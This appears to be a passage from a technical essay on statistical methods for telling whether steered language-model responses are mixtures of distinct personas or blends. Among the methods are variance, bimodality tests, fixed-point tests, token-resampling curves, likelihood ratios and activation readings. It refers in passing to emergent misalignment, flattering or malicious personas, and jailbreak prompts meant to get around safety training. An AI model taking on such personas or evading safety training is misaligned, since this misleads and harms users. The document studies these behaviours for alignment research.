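In *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) derive the same updating rule for models trained on several reasoning strategies at once. They trained models on puzzles about converting some resources into others using given rules. Each puzzle came with two worked solutions, not labeled by strategy. One used breadth-first search, which tries every option one step away before going deeper, and the other used depth-first search, which follows one option as far as it will go before turning back.

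Both solutions begin by examining the starting position in the same way, so this opening leaves the weights unchanged. The strategies diverge at the next step. One of them now has zero probability of having produced the text, so its weight drops to 0 and the other's rises to 1.

The trained models behaved much like this ideal mixture. Given eight attempts at each of 200 puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters produced a correct solution of each type for 189 of them. Li and colleagues also counted responses that changed strategy partway, across four model sizes and 4,000 responses at each stage of training. They found 43 after the first pass through the training data and one after the fifth.

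So ordinary training can teach a model to vary its strategy between responses and keep to it within each one. But the experiment did not involve steering, and its strategies differ much more sharply than most personas do. Li and colleagues expect the weights to settle more slowly in ordinary language, where different approaches can share long openings or use similar wording. For example, both advisers might begin with "That's a big decision, and it's good that you're asking." If both were equally likely to write that sentence, it would leave the mixture's weights unchanged.

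Li and colleagues also point out that the updating rule describes the probabilities of the text, not the circuits that compute them. A model could follow the rule perfectly without storing anything that corresponds to a weight.

Measurements in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) suggest that something like this updating happens with personas. The researchers took text written in the voices of three role personas and measured each token's surprise, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave it. The opening tokens were much more surprising with a plain prompt than with one that described the role. The gap between the two prompts' running averages of surprise then shrank over several dozen tokens. The paper interprets this as the weight moving from the usual Assistant to the role persona.

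A mixture predicts a shrinking gap. If the plain prompt gives the role persona a weight of w, the total extra surprise over a response can't exceed log(1/w). For a weight of 0.001, that limit is 6.9, or an average of 0.14 per token over the first fifty tokens. But any model that adapts to the style of the preceding text would show some decline, whether or not its behaviour is a mixture of fixed personas. The curves are also running averages that include the surprise from early tokens, so the model may adapt sooner than they suggest. Finding when the model settles on a persona in a particular response requires measurements at individual tokens.

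### The objection that everything is a mixture

Wolf and colleagues observe that a model's distribution "can be written as some mixture of components". This is true of any distribution, so it is a weak basis for a claim about personas. For example, a model might always recommend a modest stake in the restaurant but mention the lease in only some responses. Its behaviour is then a mixture of a component that mentions the lease and one that doesn't. At the extreme, every possible response could be its own component, with a weight equal to its probability.

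Adding personas makes the problem worse. If the family of personas in *PICLe* includes a moderate adviser, a perfect blend of A and B counts as a mixture that puts all its weight on that adviser. With enough personas, no set of responses could rule out a mixture.

The claim is testable only if the components, pA and pB, are estimated from something other than the intermediate responses. The obvious choice is responses at full steering strength in each direction. The mixture formula then has one unknown, w. It predicts, for example, that the probability of any kind of response at an intermediate strength lies between its probabilities under the two endpoint personas.

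Suppose the fully cautious model recommends a modest stake in 4% of responses and the fully reckless one does so in 10%. A mixture of the two must recommend a modest stake in 4% to 10% of responses, whatever the value of w. If the model at the intermediate setting does so in 60%, it is not a mixture of those two personas. The same test applies to a single token, such as "some" in the earlier table. Both advisers give "some" a probability of 0.19 as the next word after "You should invest", so a mixture must do so too, and a probability of 0.52 would rule out a mixture.

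Choosing the endpoints takes judgement. "Full strength" could mean the strength at which the trait score stops rising or the highest strength at which the text is still coherent, and the two may give different characters. Wolf and colleagues faced a similar difficulty because they could not extract a model's true components, so they trained a separate copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. When a mixture of two chosen endpoints doesn't fit, the responses may be blends, but the endpoints may also be poor stand-ins, or some responses may come from a third persona, such as the ordinary Assistant.

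## Telling mixtures from blends by comparing many responses

A researcher can test for a mixture using finished responses alone, without access to the model's token probabilities. The test compares responses at an intermediate setting with responses from the two endpoint personas. Suppose that A is a flatterer, B is a critic, and a user asks whether the opening of a novel is any good. The steps are:

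1. Fix one question and one setting, including the prompt, the steering vector, its strength and the layer. Use a temperature of 1.
2. Draw about 150 responses or more, each in a new conversation.
3. Score several features of each response separately, such as praise, agreement and mention of faults. Score coherence too, and count refusals apart from the rest.
4. Do the same at full strength in each direction, to learn how A and B score.
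5. Repeat at several strengths in between, and then on other questions, keeping each question's results apart.

Existing evaluations cover some of these steps. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They score eight behaviours separately, including deception and sycophancy, and draw ten responses to each free-form prompt. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment misbehaved in quite different ways. However, a test for personas needs to score each response on several behaviours. This study uses a different set of questions for each behaviour, so its results can't show whether the same responses are both deceptive and sycophantic.

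### The spread of a single score

The simplest check is how widely the scores vary. Let μA and μB be the two personas' mean scores, and let σA² and σB² be the variances of their scores. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root.) A mixture with weight w on A has

variance = w·σA² + (1 − w)·σB² + w(1 − w)(μA − μB)²

The first two terms are the variation within each persona. The last is the between-persona variance, which comes from the gap between them.

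If the flatterer averages 90 for flattery, the critic averages 10, and each has a standard deviation of 8, an equal mixture has a variance of 64 + 0.25 × 80² = 1,664 and so a standard deviation of about 41. A blend with the same mean of 50 might have a standard deviation of about 8, like either persona alone. The gap is also large when one persona is rare. In the earlier example of a mean malice score of 5, one wholly malicious response in twenty gives a standard deviation of about 22, while faint unpleasantness in every response gives a standard deviation of only a few points.

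In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) prompted seven models to play people with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and fill in a 12-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. The mean scores were 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0, with standard deviations of 1.5, 4.0 and 2.6. If the moderate answers were a mixture of the low and high personas, the high persona would need a weight of 0.62 to give a mean of 18.5, and the standard deviation would be about 13.7. The actual standard deviation was only 4.0, even though it pools seven models and three wordings of the prompt, which had different means.

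This rules out a mixture of the low and high personas but does not establish a blend, because the score is a sum of 12 items. A model that randomly answered each item as either the low or the high persona would also have a standard deviation of about 4. The spread within a single model can be much smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.5's moderate answers had a standard deviation of 0.8, which is too small for random switching between items.

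### Looking for two peaks

A histogram shows more than the variance, including whether the scores have a separate peak for each persona.

The dip test is a standard way to check whether two peaks could be due to chance. It plots, for every score x, the share of responses that scored x or less, which climbs from 0 to 1. If the scores have one peak, the curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it, but if they have two, it steepens, flattens and steepens again. *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) defines the dip as the largest vertical gap between the data's curve and the closest curve of a single-peaked distribution. Half the responses at 0 and half at 100 would give a dip of 0.25, the largest possible. The test then compares the dip with those of random samples from a flat distribution, the single-peaked shape most easily mistaken for two peaks.

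The dip test misses many mixtures. Two equal bell curves form a single hump unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart, and just beyond that distance the valley between them is very shallow. In simulations in *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, the test needed a distance of about 2.4 standard deviations even with 31,000 draws. According to Maechler's software documentation, *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, a distance of three is usually not enough for a significant result with only 50 draws from each curve. Two personas that differ only slightly in how much they flatter could therefore form a mixture that the test would almost never detect.

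Another method fits one bell curve to the scores, then a weighted sum of two, and compares the fits. Two curves always fit at least as well as one, so the comparison includes a penalty for complexity. One curve has two adjustable numbers (a mean and a standard deviation), and two curves have five, including the weight. For 200 responses, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets the penalty for the three extra numbers at 3 × ln(200), or about 16 points. Two curves are preferred only if they improve the fit, measured as twice the gain in log-likelihood, by more than this penalty. *KitBase Expanded*, a study of rice mutants that uses the method on the sizes of DNA deletions, treats an advantage of more than 10 points after subtracting the penalty as strong evidence for two components.

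This comparison can detect components that merge into one hump, but it can also mistake a single skewed hump for two components. In *Good things peak in pairs*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) show a similar error in the bimodality coefficient, which is computed from a distribution's skew and the weight of its tails. A skewed sample with one obvious peak got a higher coefficient than a similar sample with two. Scores for an unwanted trait are often skewed, with most responses near 0 and a tail of higher ones. Pfister and colleagues recommend using the coefficient together with the dip test, and inspecting the histogram when they disagree.

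The reference responses from step 4 allow a more specific test than fitting any two curves. A researcher can mix the histograms of A and B, choose the w that fits best, and check whether the result matches the intermediate responses. Suppose the flatterer usually scores 90 and the critic 10, but the intermediate responses have peaks at 35 and 65. They would pass a general test for two peaks but fail this one. They are not a mixture of A and B, though they could be a mixture of two blends.

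### Whether features go together

In a mixture, a response's features should also tend to appear together or be absent together. Suppose a judge checks each response for four features: it predicts that the novel will sell, compares the writer to someone famous, compliments the writer personally, and mentions no faults. The flatterer tends to show all four and the critic none. At an intermediate setting, responses show two of the four on average. The table gives the share of responses with each number of features under three assumptions.

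| Assumption | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture, A always shows each feature and B never does | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 4 |
| Equal mixture, A shows each feature 90% of the time and B 10% | 32.8% | 14.8% | 4.9% | 14.8% | 32.8% | 2.92 |
| Each feature has an independent even chance | 6.25% | 25% | 37.5% | 25% | 6.25% | 1 |

The variance of 2.92 is the sum of the within-persona and between-persona variances. Within each persona, the number of features has a variance of 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. The personas average 3.6 and 0.4 features, so the between-persona variance is 0.25 × 3.2² = 2.56.

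The correlation between any two features is 0.64 in this mixture, but would be 0 if the features were independent. A response that compliments the writer probably comes from the flatterer, so the probability that it also predicts good sales is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.5 across all responses. This test can work where the dip test fails, because several weak clues that agree can identify a persona even when the personas' scores on each trait overlap heavily.

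Some features correlate for reasons other than a mixture. Long responses have room for more features, and a critic who compliments the writer may also be more likely to predict good sales. The reference responses show how strongly the features correlate within A alone and within B alone. A mixture should add to this correlation, and the added correlation should mostly disappear once the researcher sorts the responses by persona.

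A lack of correlation between features does not show that a response is a blend. A moderately flattering character might have an even chance of doing each of the four things. A response could instead alternate between a flatterer and a critic, with a coin toss deciding who writes each sentence and each feature depending on a different sentence. In both cases, the chances of seeing zero, one, two, three or four of the features are 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. Yes-or-no features can't separate the two cases because they don't record degree, so mild praise and gushing praise may both count as "yes".

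Graded scores help distinguish the moderate character from the alternating response. If the judge rates each feature from 0 to 100, the moderate character should score near the middle on each one, while the alternating response should score near 0 on some and near 100 on others. This can fail for a blend that combines traits at full strength. A character who always compliments the writer and always lists the faults would also have extreme scores. However, the same features would be high in every response, whereas random alternation would change which ones were high. If the alternation always followed the same order, the researcher would have to read the responses for changes of voice.

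### Personas that develop along the way

Features that are correlated across responses suggest that something about the whole response varies, such as which persona wrote it. But a model can produce the same correlations without choosing a persona at the start, if each choice makes similar choices more likely later in the response.

The Pólya urn, a standard example in probability theory, shows why. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The probability of drawing red, red and then blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12.

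Suppose a second player picks a coin at random from a collection in which every chance of "red" from 0 to 1 is equally common, then tosses it three times. The probability of red, red, blue is again 1/12. Although the first player's choices reinforce themselves and the second player makes a single choice at the start, any given sequence is equally likely under both methods, whatever its length. Comparing finished sequences therefore can't reveal which player produced them, however many there are.

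If red stands for a flattering feature and blue for its absence, the urn is a simple model of a response that develops a persona as it goes. With nine balls of each colour and 32 added after each draw, the number of reds in four draws has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2.92, and the correlation between any two draws is 0.64. The mixture in which the personas show each feature 90% and 10% of the time has exactly the same mean, variance and correlation, but the urn gives exactly two reds 9.7% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the mixture. This is because the urn is equivalent to a whole range of personas, most of them near one extreme or the other. If the player added only one ball each time, the draws would be close to independent.

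The urn is also closer to how a language model works, because responses to the same prompt diverge as the model samples different tokens. They are still a mixture if each finished response belongs wholly to one persona, because the definition concerns the responses, not how the model produced them.

### Comparing several strengths

Another way to tell mixtures from blends is to compare responses across several steering strengths. In a mixture where strength changes only how often each persona appears, the peaks in the distribution of scores stay in place, and one grows as the other shrinks. In a blend, a single peak moves from one persona's usual score to the other's.

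Falmagne discovered a more exact version of this in 1968, while studying mixtures in psychology. Ashby (2024), in *On using the fixed-point property of binary mixtures to discriminate among models*, gives the short proof. Let gA(x) and gB(x) be the heights of the two personas' score distributions at x. The mixture's height is

f(x) = w·gA(x) + (1 − w)·gB(x)

If the two distributions cross at some score x*, both have the same height c there. The mixture's height at x* is then w·c + (1 − w)·c = c for every w, so the distributions for all strengths pass through the same point. In the earlier example, the word "some" has a probability of 0.19 in every mixture of the two financial advisers for the same reason.

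Suppose the critic's scores average 30 and the flatterer's average 70, both with a standard deviation of 10. The two personas' score curves cross at 50, and about 6% of each persona's responses score between 45 and 55. Any mixture of the two therefore also has about 6% of its responses in that range. If a blend's mean moved gradually from 30 to 70 with the same spread, the share of responses in that range would rise from about 6% to 38% when the mean reached 50, then fall back to 6%.

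The crossing point need not be halfway between the means. In an example from *How to Assess the Existence of Competing Strategies in Cognitive Tasks*, two distributions of response times have means of 500 and 600 milliseconds but cross at about 590, because the slower distribution is more spread out.

In *Specificity and sensitivity of the fixed-point test for binary mixture distributions*, Couto, Lebreton and van Maanen (2023) describe a way to test this. They first check that the conditions produce different results. Then they smooth the histogram for each condition, find where each pair of curves crosses, and test whether the crossings coincide. The test requires at least three conditions, because two would give only one pair of curves and no other crossing to compare.

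They tested the procedure on response times from 44 people, who had chosen between lotteries either by calculating expected values or by following their own preferences. They combined these responses in known proportions to create cases in which the mixing weight changed and cases in which it did not. The procedure scored 64% at best on a measure of accuracy where guessing scores 50% and a perfect result scores 100%. It did no better than chance when people's speed also changed between conditions.

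Researchers who study language models can draw far more responses than the 40 per person in each condition that Couto and colleagues used, so their crossing points should be less noisy. More data would not solve every problem, though. van Maanen, Couto and Lebreton (2016), in *Three Boundary Conditions for Computing the Fixed-Point Property in Binary Mixture Data*, identify three cases in which the test can mislead:

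- **The conditions barely differ.** The distributions are then nearly identical, and the test can report a shared crossing point that has nothing to do with a mixture.
- **The personas are very far apart.** Few responses fall near the crossing point, so its position is hard to estimate. Heavy smoothing recovers it but can erase the two peaks, which are better evidence of a mixture anyway.
- **The personas themselves change.** If the distributions for A and B shift between conditions, the crossing point can shift too, even though every response still comes from A or B.

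The last problem is the most serious for steering. A stronger push towards the flatterer may make the flatterer both more common and more gushing, so both peaks might move up the scale as their heights change. Researchers should look at the peaks before they run the test. Two peaks that move slightly suggest a mixture of changing personas, while one peak that crosses the whole scale suggests a blend. Van Maanen and colleagues consider a shared crossing point very unlikely without a mixture, though it does not prove one.

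### Scores that create or hide a mixture

**Pooled questions.** Different questions may need different steering strengths to bring out a persona, so pooled scores can have two peaks even when no single question produces both personas. Pooling can also create correlations between features. Suppose each of four features appears independently in 90% of responses to one question and 10% of responses to another. If equal numbers of responses to each question are pooled, the feature count has a variance of 2.92 and any two features have a correlation of 0.64, as in the earlier mixture, even though the features are uncorrelated within each question. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) set steering strengths to reach a requested mean score across questions, and they warn that individual answers can differ from that mean.

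**Forced choices.** A response that picks one of two options has to look like one extreme or the other. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), steering moved the probability of choosing a particular task from about 0.05 to about 0.95, averaged over six personas. At a probability of 0.5, these choices cannot distinguish a mixture from one undecided character. Drawing more answers would not help, because the mean of a yes-or-no score determines its whole distribution. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, forced-choice answers changed in steps as steering strength rose, which the paper attributes to the format. A better test would ask for a choice and an explanation, then score features of the explanation.

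**Cut-offs and saturated scales.** Domingues and colleagues count a coherent response as misaligned if it scores below 30 on a scale where 100 is fully aligned. If every response scored close to 30, about half might fall below the cut-off, giving a misalignment rate of about 50% even though the responses barely differed. They repeat their comparisons with cut-offs from 10 to 50 to see how much the ranking of models depends on this choice. A scale can also hide real differences when answers bunch near the top, as they did for models trained on insecure code in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. Two personas that both score near the maximum will look like one, even if a reader could easily tell them apart.

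Jin and colleagues and Domingues and colleagues both score a response by averaging the judge's possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, so a score of 50 may hide an even split between 0 and 100. For a blend, the judge should put nearly all its probability on numbers around 50. A split could come from a response that alternates between personas, is incoherent, or is hard for the judge to classify. Researchers can tell a blend from a split by keeping the probabilities and using them to compute the standard deviation of the possible ratings, which would be near 0 for a blend and 50 for an even split.

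**Judges that give extreme scores.** Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, had two judges score the same 100 completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They had chosen roughly equal numbers of completions with low, middle and high scores. GPT-4.1-mini gave 81% of them a 0 or a 10, compared with 39% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The judges agreed fairly well on which completions were better (a rank correlation of 0.60), so either would be adequate for many comparisons of averages, but a histogram of GPT-4.1-mini's scores would look much more like a mixture.

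This matters because GPT-4.1-mini is a common judge, used by both Jin and colleagues and Domingues and colleagues. A simple check is to write some mildly flattering reviews by hand and mix them in with the model's responses. If the judge scores the handwritten reviews near 0 or 100, two peaks in its scores for the model's responses are weak evidence of a mixture.

### How many responses to draw

How many responses a researcher needs depends mostly on how rare a persona they want to detect. If a share q of responses come from a persona, the chance that it is missing from n independent responses is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q).

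| Share of responses from the rare persona | Responses needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The required number of responses is roughly three divided by the persona's share. Jin et al. and Domingues et al. draw ten responses per question, which is reasonable for averages over many questions but would miss a persona with a 2% share about 82% of the time. Pooling 15 responses from each of ten questions would be enough only if the persona appeared at a similar rate on all of them. If it appeared on just one question, it would take about 149 responses to that question.

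Telling a mixture from a blend takes fewer responses when the personas are common. With 50 responses, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.14, so a true correlation of 0.64 should be obvious. Estimating the mixing weight takes more responses. For an equal mixture, 150 responses give a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 8 percentage points, if the judge can identify the persona in each response.

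One response flagged as a rare persona is weak evidence for that persona, because judges make mistakes. A persona with a 2% share should write about three of 149 responses, but a judge that wrongly flags 2% of ordinary responses would also add about three false flags. With so few flagged responses, a person can feasibly read them all. Drawing about 460 responses would give a 95% chance of at least five real examples, enough to begin checking whether they show the same character.

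## Telling mixtures from blends inside one response

Comparing finished responses can show that a setting produces a mixture, but not when each response's persona became fixed or whether it might still have changed. Researchers can investigate this by following a single response token by token. They can regenerate the rest of the response from each point, compare the response's probability under the two personas, or read the model's activations while it generates the text.

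### Cutting a response and regenerating the rest

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, describe a way to find the tokens at which a response could have gone somewhere else. For the question about the opening of a novel, with a flatterer and a critic as the endpoint personas, the steps would be:

1. Sample one response at the intermediate setting.
2. Cut it just before one of its tokens, and list the tokens that the model might write there, with their probabilities. Bigelow and colleagues keep up to ten, each with a probability of at least 5%.
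3. Add each of those tokens in turn and let the model finish the response many times. Bigelow and colleagues collect 30 continuations for each token.
4. Have a judge label each continuation as the flatterer's or the critic's.
5. Work out the flatterer's share of the continuations for each token, then average these shares, weighting each by the token's probability.
6. Repeat at every token, and plot the average share against the position of the cut.

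Suppose the model opens with "What" 60% of the time and "The" 40% of the time. The flatterer writes 95% of the continuations after "What" and 10% of those after "The". The curve starts at 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61. If the sampled response opens with "What", the next point is 0.95, so that one word removes most of the uncertainty.

Bigelow and colleagues start from the response that takes the most probable token at every step. This would work badly for personas because it shows only one persona per question. Sampling several responses and plotting a separate curve for each would work better. Averaging the curves would hide how each one changes, because a persona's average weight in a mixture stays the same as the text grows.

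### The curve to expect in each case

In the published experiments, the outcome is usually a final answer, such as option B in a multiple-choice question. A persona is harder to label. A single label for the whole response would hide the changes of voice in an alternating response, so it is better for the judge to label only the first sentence after the cut.

The judge also needs a third category for sentences that suit a character between the endpoints. Without it, the judge would have to label a mildly flattering sentence either flattering or critical. A blend's curve might then stay near one half, as if either persona could still be producing the response. A fourth category, "other", can catch incoherent text.

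The table gives invented percentages for the flatterer, the character in between and the critic, in that order, with cuts at the start of each sentence.

| Case | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, in a response that turns out flattering | 50 / 0 / 50 | 90 / 0 / 10 | 99 / 0 / 1 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Alternation in a fixed order | 50 / 0 / 50 | 5 / 0 / 95 | 95 / 0 / 5 | 5 / 0 / 95 |
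| Alternation with a coin toss before each sentence | 50 / 0 / 50 | 50 / 0 / 50 | 50 / 0 / 50 | 50 / 0 / 50 |
| Blend | 5 / 90 / 5 | 5 / 90 / 5 | 5 / 90 / 5 | 5 / 90 / 5 |

In a mixture, the share of continuations in one persona starts at the mixing weight, then moves toward 0 or 100 percent and stays there. If the personas alternate in a fixed order, the share crosses from one side to the other repeatedly. If a coin toss picks the persona before each sentence, the crossings are visible only when some cuts fall mid-sentence, where the share will be near 0 or 100 percent. A blend produces the same intermediate character wherever the cut falls. It is still necessary to read some of the continuations, because several different characters could count as "in between".

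Like finished responses, these curves can't show whether the model chose a persona at the start or developed one along the way, because they depend only on the probabilities of the text.

### What resampling has found

Bigelow and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on seven tasks. Two involved manipulating symbols, two used maths problems, two used general questions, and one asked for a short story with one of two given endings. They analysed 30 examples from each task and used a second model, Gemini Flash, to extract the outcomes. They then used a statistical test to look for sudden breaks in each curve.

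One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. At first, the most common final answer among the continuations was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the response named Mia Sara, who was born in 1967, and from then on nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara. In one maths problem, the most common answer changed at a less obvious place, an opening parenthesis that introduced an unneeded detail.

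The share of responses with at least one break ranged from 0% for keeping track of coin flips to 63% for joining the last letters of names. For stories, the task most like writing in a persona, the share was only 7%. Most curves without a break came from responses where the model favoured one outcome throughout.

An early break followed by a long flat stretch would be much better evidence of a mixture of personas than a break near the end. The curve for a final answer always ends at 0 or 1, because nothing is left to regenerate by the last token. On three of the tasks, many breaks came near the end and may only mark where the answer appears.

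A response can also pass many forks without taking them. If the model has a 1% chance at each of 100 tokens of sampling one that would send the response elsewhere, the chance that this never happens is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Bigelow and colleagues estimated this chance for each response, counting only large changes in the outcome, and the averages for the seven tasks ranged from 13% to 33%. In a mixture, the forks between personas should be concentrated near the beginning, whereas if personas alternate within a response, the forks should keep appearing.

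Small jumps in a curve may be noise. With 30 continuations, the estimate of a true share of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.09, so differences of 0.2 between neighbouring points will be common in a long response. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, using 200 continuations and, for a few questions, 1,000. The curves became smooth except at a few sharp breaks, and the remaining noise shrank with the square root of the number of continuations, as it would for independent draws.

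The main drawback is the amount of computation, since analysing one response in the original study took about a million tokens. *Forking Fast* reduces this by finding the breaks first and then pooling neighbouring points between them. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, pooling helped about as much as tripling the number of continuations, though it did slightly worse than the raw data around the largest breaks. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a simpler method, regenerating only from the start of each sentence, which should be often enough to catch most changes of persona.

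None of these studies labelled personas. *Forking Fast* sorts outcomes into five categories, including "other", so adding a third category is not technically difficult. But its results cover only multiple-choice answers, and a judge's errors in labelling personas would add noise that sampling more continuations could not remove.

### Critical windows

*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) gives a theory of why an outcome can be settled suddenly. It uses the term "critical window" for a short stretch in which a feature of the output is decided. Its example is a model that writes stories about cats or dogs. If someone deletes the last few words of a cat story and the model finishes it again, the story will probably still be about a cat. If they delete everything back to before the first mention of the cat, the new story may be about a dog. The critical window lies between those two cuts.

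The theory assumes that the model's output is a mixture of components, such as cat stories and dog stories, but does not restrict what the components look like. It measures how different two components are by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

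For a mixture of personas A and B, the main result has a simple form. Before the window, openings by A look almost the same as openings from the whole mixture, so regenerating from one gives the whole mixture again. After the window, openings by A and B hardly overlap. If the distance between them is at least 1 − ε², regenerating from an opening by A gives a distribution whose distance from A's own responses is at most

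ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

where W is the weight of B divided by the weight of A. With equal weights and a distance of 0.99, ε is 0.1 and the bound is about 0.17. If A has a weight of only 0.05, W is 19 and the same distance gives a bound above 1, which says nothing. The distance would have to be 0.9999 to bring the bound down to about 0.14. A rare persona therefore needs more distinctive text before the theory guarantees that a response will stay with it.

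Critical windows are short only when the components differ sharply. If a model always begins a safe answer with a refusal, a reader can tell within a few tokens whether the answer is safe. Li and colleagues also analyse a gradual case, in which a strong problem solver takes a step forward with probability 0.5 + Δ and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. The window's length is then proportional to 1/Δ², however long the response is. If sentences with praise made up 60% of a flatterer's text and 40% of a critic's, the window would be about four times as long as with 70% and 30%.

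To check the theory, they had Llama-3.1-8B fill in five blanks, each with a choice of two words, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". They then cut the answers at different points and regenerated the rest. The probability of getting the original answers back jumped exactly where each chosen word appeared.

They also tested three models on seven sets of reasoning questions. They defined a critical window as a rise of more than 0.5 in the probability of the original answer between one cut and the next. On a set of competition maths problems, critical windows appeared in 42.2% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B, 30.2% from Phi-3 and 16.6% from Qwen-2.5. Responses with a critical window were less accurate on every set of questions.

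A critical window shows that some feature of a response has been decided, but that feature need not be the persona. A blended adviser might decide in the second sentence whether to mention the lease, which would also produce a window. Similarly, the five blanks have five separate windows, and no persona connects them. A better test would plot separate curves for praise, agreement and mention of faults. In a mixture of a flatterer and a critic, most of these curves should settle at about the same point.

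### The running likelihood ratio

Another way to follow a response is to keep its text fixed and ask how probable each token is under each persona. The researcher runs the finished text through the model twice, once at the fully A setting and once at the fully B setting, and records the probability of every token. This takes two passes instead of thousands of continuations. With yᵢ for the i-th token, the running log-likelihood ratio after t tokens is

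Lₜ = Σ [log pA(yᵢ | earlier text) − log pB(yᵢ | earlier text)], summed over i from 1 to t

By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of persona A in a mixture after t tokens are log(w/(1 − w)) + Lₜ, where w is A's weight in the mixture and Lₜ is the log-likelihood ratio of A to B. Each token that is twice as likely under A as under B adds 0.69 to Lₜ. In a mixture, Lₜ should rise or fall until the persona is clear, while under alternation it should rise during A's stretches and fall during B's.

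*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) sets out the conditions for comparing a text's probabilities under two models. One is that both models must split the text into the same tokens, as two settings of one model always do. Li and colleagues suggest using a likelihood ratio to detect a switch into harmful behaviour. They tested such ratios on five types of jailbreak, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The ratios flagged harmful prompts at five to ten times the rate they flagged harmless ones.

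A blend is harder to recognise from this line alone. The ratio may stay near zero because every token suits both personas, but it would also stay near zero for bland text written by either one. It may drift steadily towards A if the blended character is a little closer to A.

A third pass, at the intermediate setting that produced the text, gives a stronger test. A mixture can never give a text a higher probability than the higher of the two personas' probabilities. In the earlier log-averaging example, "some" had a probability of 0.52 at the intermediate setting and 0.19 under either persona. Five tokens like that would make the text about 150 times as likely at the intermediate setting as under either persona, which would rule out a mixture of those two.

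The ratio can also mislead, because the model adapts to the text so far at both settings, as it did with the plain prompt in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*. After a page of flattery, the model may predict more flattery even at the critic's setting. The line then levels off although the flatterer is still writing, so a flat stretch does not mean the response has become a blend.

### Activation traces and the constant that steering adds

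Researchers can also measure how far the model's activations point in a persona's direction while it writes. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, do this at every token. With hₜ for the activation at token t and v for the persona's steering vector, the reading is

sₜ = (v · hₜ) / ‖v‖

where v · hₜ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. For v = (2, 0) and an activation of (1.2, 0.7), the reading is 1.2.

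If the researcher is also steering with v, part of the reading comes from the steering itself. Steering replaces hₜ with hₜ + m·v, which raises the reading by m·‖v‖. At strength m = 0.5, the activation in the example becomes (2.2, 0.7) and the reading goes from 1.2 to 2.2, whatever the model writes. Half-strength steering will therefore tend to produce a reading about halfway between the endpoints at every token, which looks like a blend even if the responses are a mixture.

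At the layer where the steering happens, the researcher can subtract m·‖v‖ from the readings. Later layers transform the added vector, so no single number will correct the readings there. The researcher can instead run the finished text through the unsteered model and take the readings from that, though these describe how the model represents the text as a reader, not its state when it wrote it. Extra training can create the same problem because, as Beckmann and Butlin point out, it can have the effect of adding a fixed vector to the activations at every token.

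Even without steering, a reading along a persona's direction may not match the persona in the text. Herrmann and colleagues tracked eight "reasoning personas" in four models, such as an explorer who tries out ideas and a verifier who checks results. On average, the interpreter was strongest at the beginning of a response and the arbiter, who commits to an answer, at the end. They also ranked the personas by their readings in each paragraph and compared the rankings with another model's labels for the text. Only two of the four models had rankings that matched the labels better than a fixed ranking by how common each persona was. The readings also did not predict whether an answer was correct any more clearly than readings along random directions.

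Herrmann and colleagues also compute a switching rate, the share of tokens at which the strongest persona changes. This rate can overstate alternation between personas, because readings fluctuate from token to token even while a model keeps the same character. Averaging the readings over a sentence or more would reduce this problem.

Activations carry some information about where a response is heading. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) combined resampling with steering in Llama-3.2 3B. In one maths problem, steering the model towards a different answer worked fairly often until token 114, where the model wrote "loss", and almost never after that. Across positions in that response, the success of steering correlated with the probability of the desired answer before steering (r = 0.57, both on logarithmic scales).

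They also trained a simple linear predictor to estimate the resampling curve from activations. It was more accurate with the model's own activations than with those of a different model given the same text (average error 0.11 versus 0.19, where 0 is perfect). The experiments were small, with four problems for steering and ten for prediction, and the outcomes were answers rather than personas. If the result extends to personas, steering a mixture towards the critic should usually fail once the flatterer is established.

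### What happens between turns

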